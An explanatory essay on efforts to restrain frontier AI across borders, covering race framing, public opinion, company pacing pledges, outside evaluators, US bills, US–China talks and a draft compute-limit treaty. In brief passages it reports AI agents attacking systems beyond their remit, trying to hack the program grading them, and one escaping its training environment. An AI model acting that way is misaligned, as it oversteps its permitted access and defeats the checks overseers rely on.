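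The name of a game can change how people play it. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had students play a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game". About two thirds cooperated under the first name and one third under the second. The students' reputations among people who knew them predicted almost nothing about who would cooperate. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) later found that the effect of such names disappeared when one player moved after seeing what the other had done. That suggests the name changes what people expect of each other more than what they want. Calling AI development a race may change expectations in the same way, though presidents and chief executives have far more information about their rivals than a label provides.

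People can also be too pessimistic about each other without anyone persuading them to be. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about climate change. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income every month to fight it, but on average respondents guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would say the same, and they guessed too low in every country. Saying yes doesn't commit anyone to paying, so the share who would actually give is surely lower than 69 per cent, but that doesn't explain the gap, because respondents were guessing what others would say. Nobody has shown that governments make the same error about each other's willingness to restrain AI. If they do, publishing what each is prepared to accept would be an easy way to help.

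Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, thinks that talk of an AI race has already done this kind of harm. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he examined whether China was racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found no support for this in China's public statements, its investment or how it concentrated resources. They add that talent was still moving between countries and that many leading models had open weights, which they would not expect in a real race. They warn that if a country races because it wrongly believes its rival is racing, the rival may start racing too.

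The evidence on China was already mixed at the time. In 2025, according to Roussel and colleagues, the head of Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Chatham House puts China's total AI investment that year at $98 billion, not far below private investment in the United States. An American official could reasonably have found it hard to tell whether China was racing to AGI or only spending heavily on AI.

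Some of those who say there is an AI race benefit from saying so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that the largest technology companies promoted the idea in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and hearings in Congress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI used competition with China as an argument against rules on copyrighted material. The companies may have believed what they said, but Chinese officials could also read the advertisements and had good reason to conclude that the Americans would not stop.

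## What is being done now to restrain AI across borders?

As of early December 2026, no state or company has accepted a limit on AI that a foreign government could check. Many people are talking about restraint, including those who build the most capable systems. A few companies have made commitments, mostly about their own conduct, and outside evaluators have started work inside two of them. The only measures between countries are statements of principle and a promised hotline.

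Nearly all of this dates from September or later. The ozone treaty came two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, so three months without an AI treaty is weak evidence that countries can't reach one.

### Public opinion

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), from Our World in Data, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive responses in each. It also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

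These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that evolved minds can't see the danger. But telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast requires no sacrifice, and the question doesn't cover what people would give up to slow it down. When Coleman and colleagues had Americans rank eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth.

Some politicians think concern about AI will affect how people vote. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll by Transformer, which published the article, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. In the same series, a Republican congressman urges his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards, and a Democratic congresswoman tells her party not to wait until 2028. But the Republican also wants America to keep moving fast, and Transformer expects spending on AI in the 2028 campaign to far exceed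 that of the 2026 midterms. A poll taken two years before an election can't show how much the issue will matter to voters compared with prices or immigration.

Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In an Ipsos survey from 2024, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The question was about products and services, so someone could approve of translation apps and still want limits on superintelligence. Even so, Chinese leaders may feel less pressure at home to slow down. Evolved psychology can't explain the gap, since Chinese and American people share it. Differences in economic growth or news coverage might explain it, and both can change.

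### What the companies have offered

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is OpenAI's closest rival. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress has sped up sharply since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

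Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He notes that parts of the second step are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law can treat rivals who agree to hold back a product as a cartel. If so, legislators could remove this obstacle by changing the law.

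Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company in the lead does have a selfish reason to like a rule that slows everyone equally. That is a reason to let somebody else write the rule, but it also means that Amodei's offer could be sincere without being selfless.

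OpenAI took a more drastic step in September, pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the pause "a real competitive cost". Tan's model of the AI race predicts that small disasters won't slow it. The two companies' reactions are evidence against that prediction, but only modest evidence, because OpenAI was releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the middle of November.

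OpenAI's fullest proposal is *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November. They want to keep building smarter AI, but want companies to agree on limits to how far it exceeds human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and they think every leading company should promise the same.

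Constantin points out that they do not propose where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle. Having to demonstrate safeguards would be a real limit if somebody independent judged the evidence, though so far nobody has that job.

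### A number to agree on

Any such limit needs a measure that rivals accept. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) publishes OpenAI's own scores, even though they show competitors where the company stands.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester has the model predict a passage one word at a time and notes the probability it gave to each word that came next. If that probability is always 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. A better model might give each word a probability of 1 in 8, for a perplexity of 8. Because lower scores are better, a limit would set a minimum score. Companies might agree, for example, not to train a model that scores below 8 until they can reliably monitor one that scores 8.

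On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He is eager to work on shared measures but finds three faults with this one. It misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies train models in two stages, and perplexity reflects only the first, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Companies could also game the measure easily. Finally, a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second, and models might then become just as capable as before while their scores stayed within the limit.

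Still, two competing companies showed each other figures they would normally keep secret, within twelve days and without any law requiring it. An agreed number would also give companies a known threshold like the one that greatly helped the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, though an experimenter checked the total in that game.

### Fourteen days

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One element is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment, and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

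In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary wait of 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would take AI to a critical level. On that assumption, the voluntary waits would total 84 days. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is roughly the extra year or two that Amodei's first essay argued could greatly reduce the risk. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

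The delays are real commitments, since a company that waits while its rivals continue gives something up. They don't seem to have alarmed investors. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, which could mean that investors value caution or think a fortnight hardly matters.

Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. That reason concerns rivals, so someone who thought humans highly cooperative by nature could also accept it if they distrusted China's government enough.

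### Who checks the companies?

Amodei's first step has gone furthest. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

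Outside evaluation is the closest thing to verification that exists for leading AI systems. It improves on taking a company's word, but evaluators come at the companies' invitation, whereas bank examiners have legal authority. No evaluator tells the Chinese government what OpenAI is training or the US government what Alibaba is training. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given American developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which would spread the practice within the United States.

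### Three bills in Congress

Most of the leading developers are American, so American law could restrain a large part of the industry without a treaty. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how much they demand:

| Bill | Main demand on developers | Support and timing |
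|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations test models, with no binding federal safety standards | No formal Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | No formal Republican backer |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | One Republican backer, and most measures start after 18 months |

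The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to directly address the pace of AI progress. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing office, could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. July 2028 is well after the 6 to 12 months Amodei is worried about, and passage in January is optimistic. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

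A national law would also matter for diplomacy. An American president who has no legal power to slow American companies can't credibly offer to do so in return for Chinese restraint.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

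When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The one definite point came from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

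Promises like this are the easiest kind to make, because each side already had reason to do what it promised. Few generals want a machine to start a war without permission. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems, and the promise covers only how armies use AI, so both countries can make their systems as capable as they like. It might still prevent an accident, and it shows that the two leaders can treat some dangers of AI as shared while they compete on other aspects of it.

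Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead. Amodei also wants to combine talks with export controls. The combination makes sense for the United States, which can slow down more safely if its lead is secure. It is less attractive to China, which would stay behind if it slowed down, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues the weaker side was much harder to persuade. If Washington were willing, it could also relax the controls in return for inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

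### The United Nations and the calls for a ban

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. The panel assesses evidence but doesn't recommend policies, and its mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

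A panel like this could still reduce the disagreement about basic facts that worries Chatham House, and climate scientists have worked through a similar body for decades. But an annual dialogue among nearly 200 countries is a slow way to restrain a handful of companies, and neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect anything.

Two public appeals in 2025 called for more restraint. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. With less than four weeks left, the understanding about military decisions is the closest governments have come. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed it, but the statement left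 open how a ban would work.

### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, have tried to fill that gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the articles of a draft treaty and explains the reasoning behind them.

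The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Members would limit training by the number of calculations it takes:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Declared in advance and monitored |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Banned |

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The ban would start at about a twentieth of that amount, so it would stop all new leading models, but people could keep using existing ones.

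To enforce the limits, members would track chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, would have to register their chips and keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training might use 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations, so small owners pose little danger, but someone who hid 1,600 could do the same number in 18 days.

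The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, then after three years a legal training run of 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵, more than it took to train GPT-4.

If inspectors or intelligence agencies found a violation, members could impose trade restrictions and sanctions, then sabotage the computers involved, and, as a last resort, use military force. They could take the same measures against countries outside the treaty.

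### Could inspectors check it?

Counting new chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them, but finding chips already sold is harder. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told Congress this week that he had been unaware of any diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed, Hashim and colleagues report. Lawmakers are still investigating. If Nvidia can lose track of its own chips under existing export controls, a treaty would need much better records.

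Inspectors would also have to know what the registered chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. The developer would hand over the training records, and an inspector would rerun a random sample of short stretches to check that each snapshot led to the next. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the stretches, rerunning 60 would expose at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

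No two states have tried this, and it works best for the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like customers using it. An inspector who saw only how busy the chips were could mistake one for the other. This problem matters more as companies rely more on reinforcement learning.

The ban on research would be hardest to police, because a few people with a modest computer can start developing a new method. The draft relies on measures such as interviews and whistleblower protection. Scher and colleagues warned that advances in AI could weaken their scheme, and this problem has worsened in the year since because AI now does part of the research itself. A country that kept within every limit on training could still use existing models to look for methods that need less computing power.

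### Will and power

Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. But political will can change quickly, so its absence now isn't strong evidence that evolved psychology rules a treaty out. When the draft appeared in November 2025, no bill in Congress would have let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and now one would. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. That is a weaker objection to this treaty than to a pause by democracies alone, because the same limits would bind China. The fear would still apply if China could cheat undetected, so governments' willingness to sign depends partly on whether they can verify compliance.

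Critics also worry that such schemes would concentrate power. Whoever supervised every large group of chips could decide who may use them, and two governments would dominate the coalition. They could threaten countries that had never joined, and an attack on a data centre could start a war. A government could also use interviews with researchers to intimidate people it disliked.

These are serious dangers, though the draft is fairer in one respect than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their weapons. Under the draft, the United States and China would also have to stop training leading models. A race would also concentrate power if somebody won it. Drafters could reduce the danger by separating inspection from punishment, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Its inspectors report what they find, and the member states decide how to respond.
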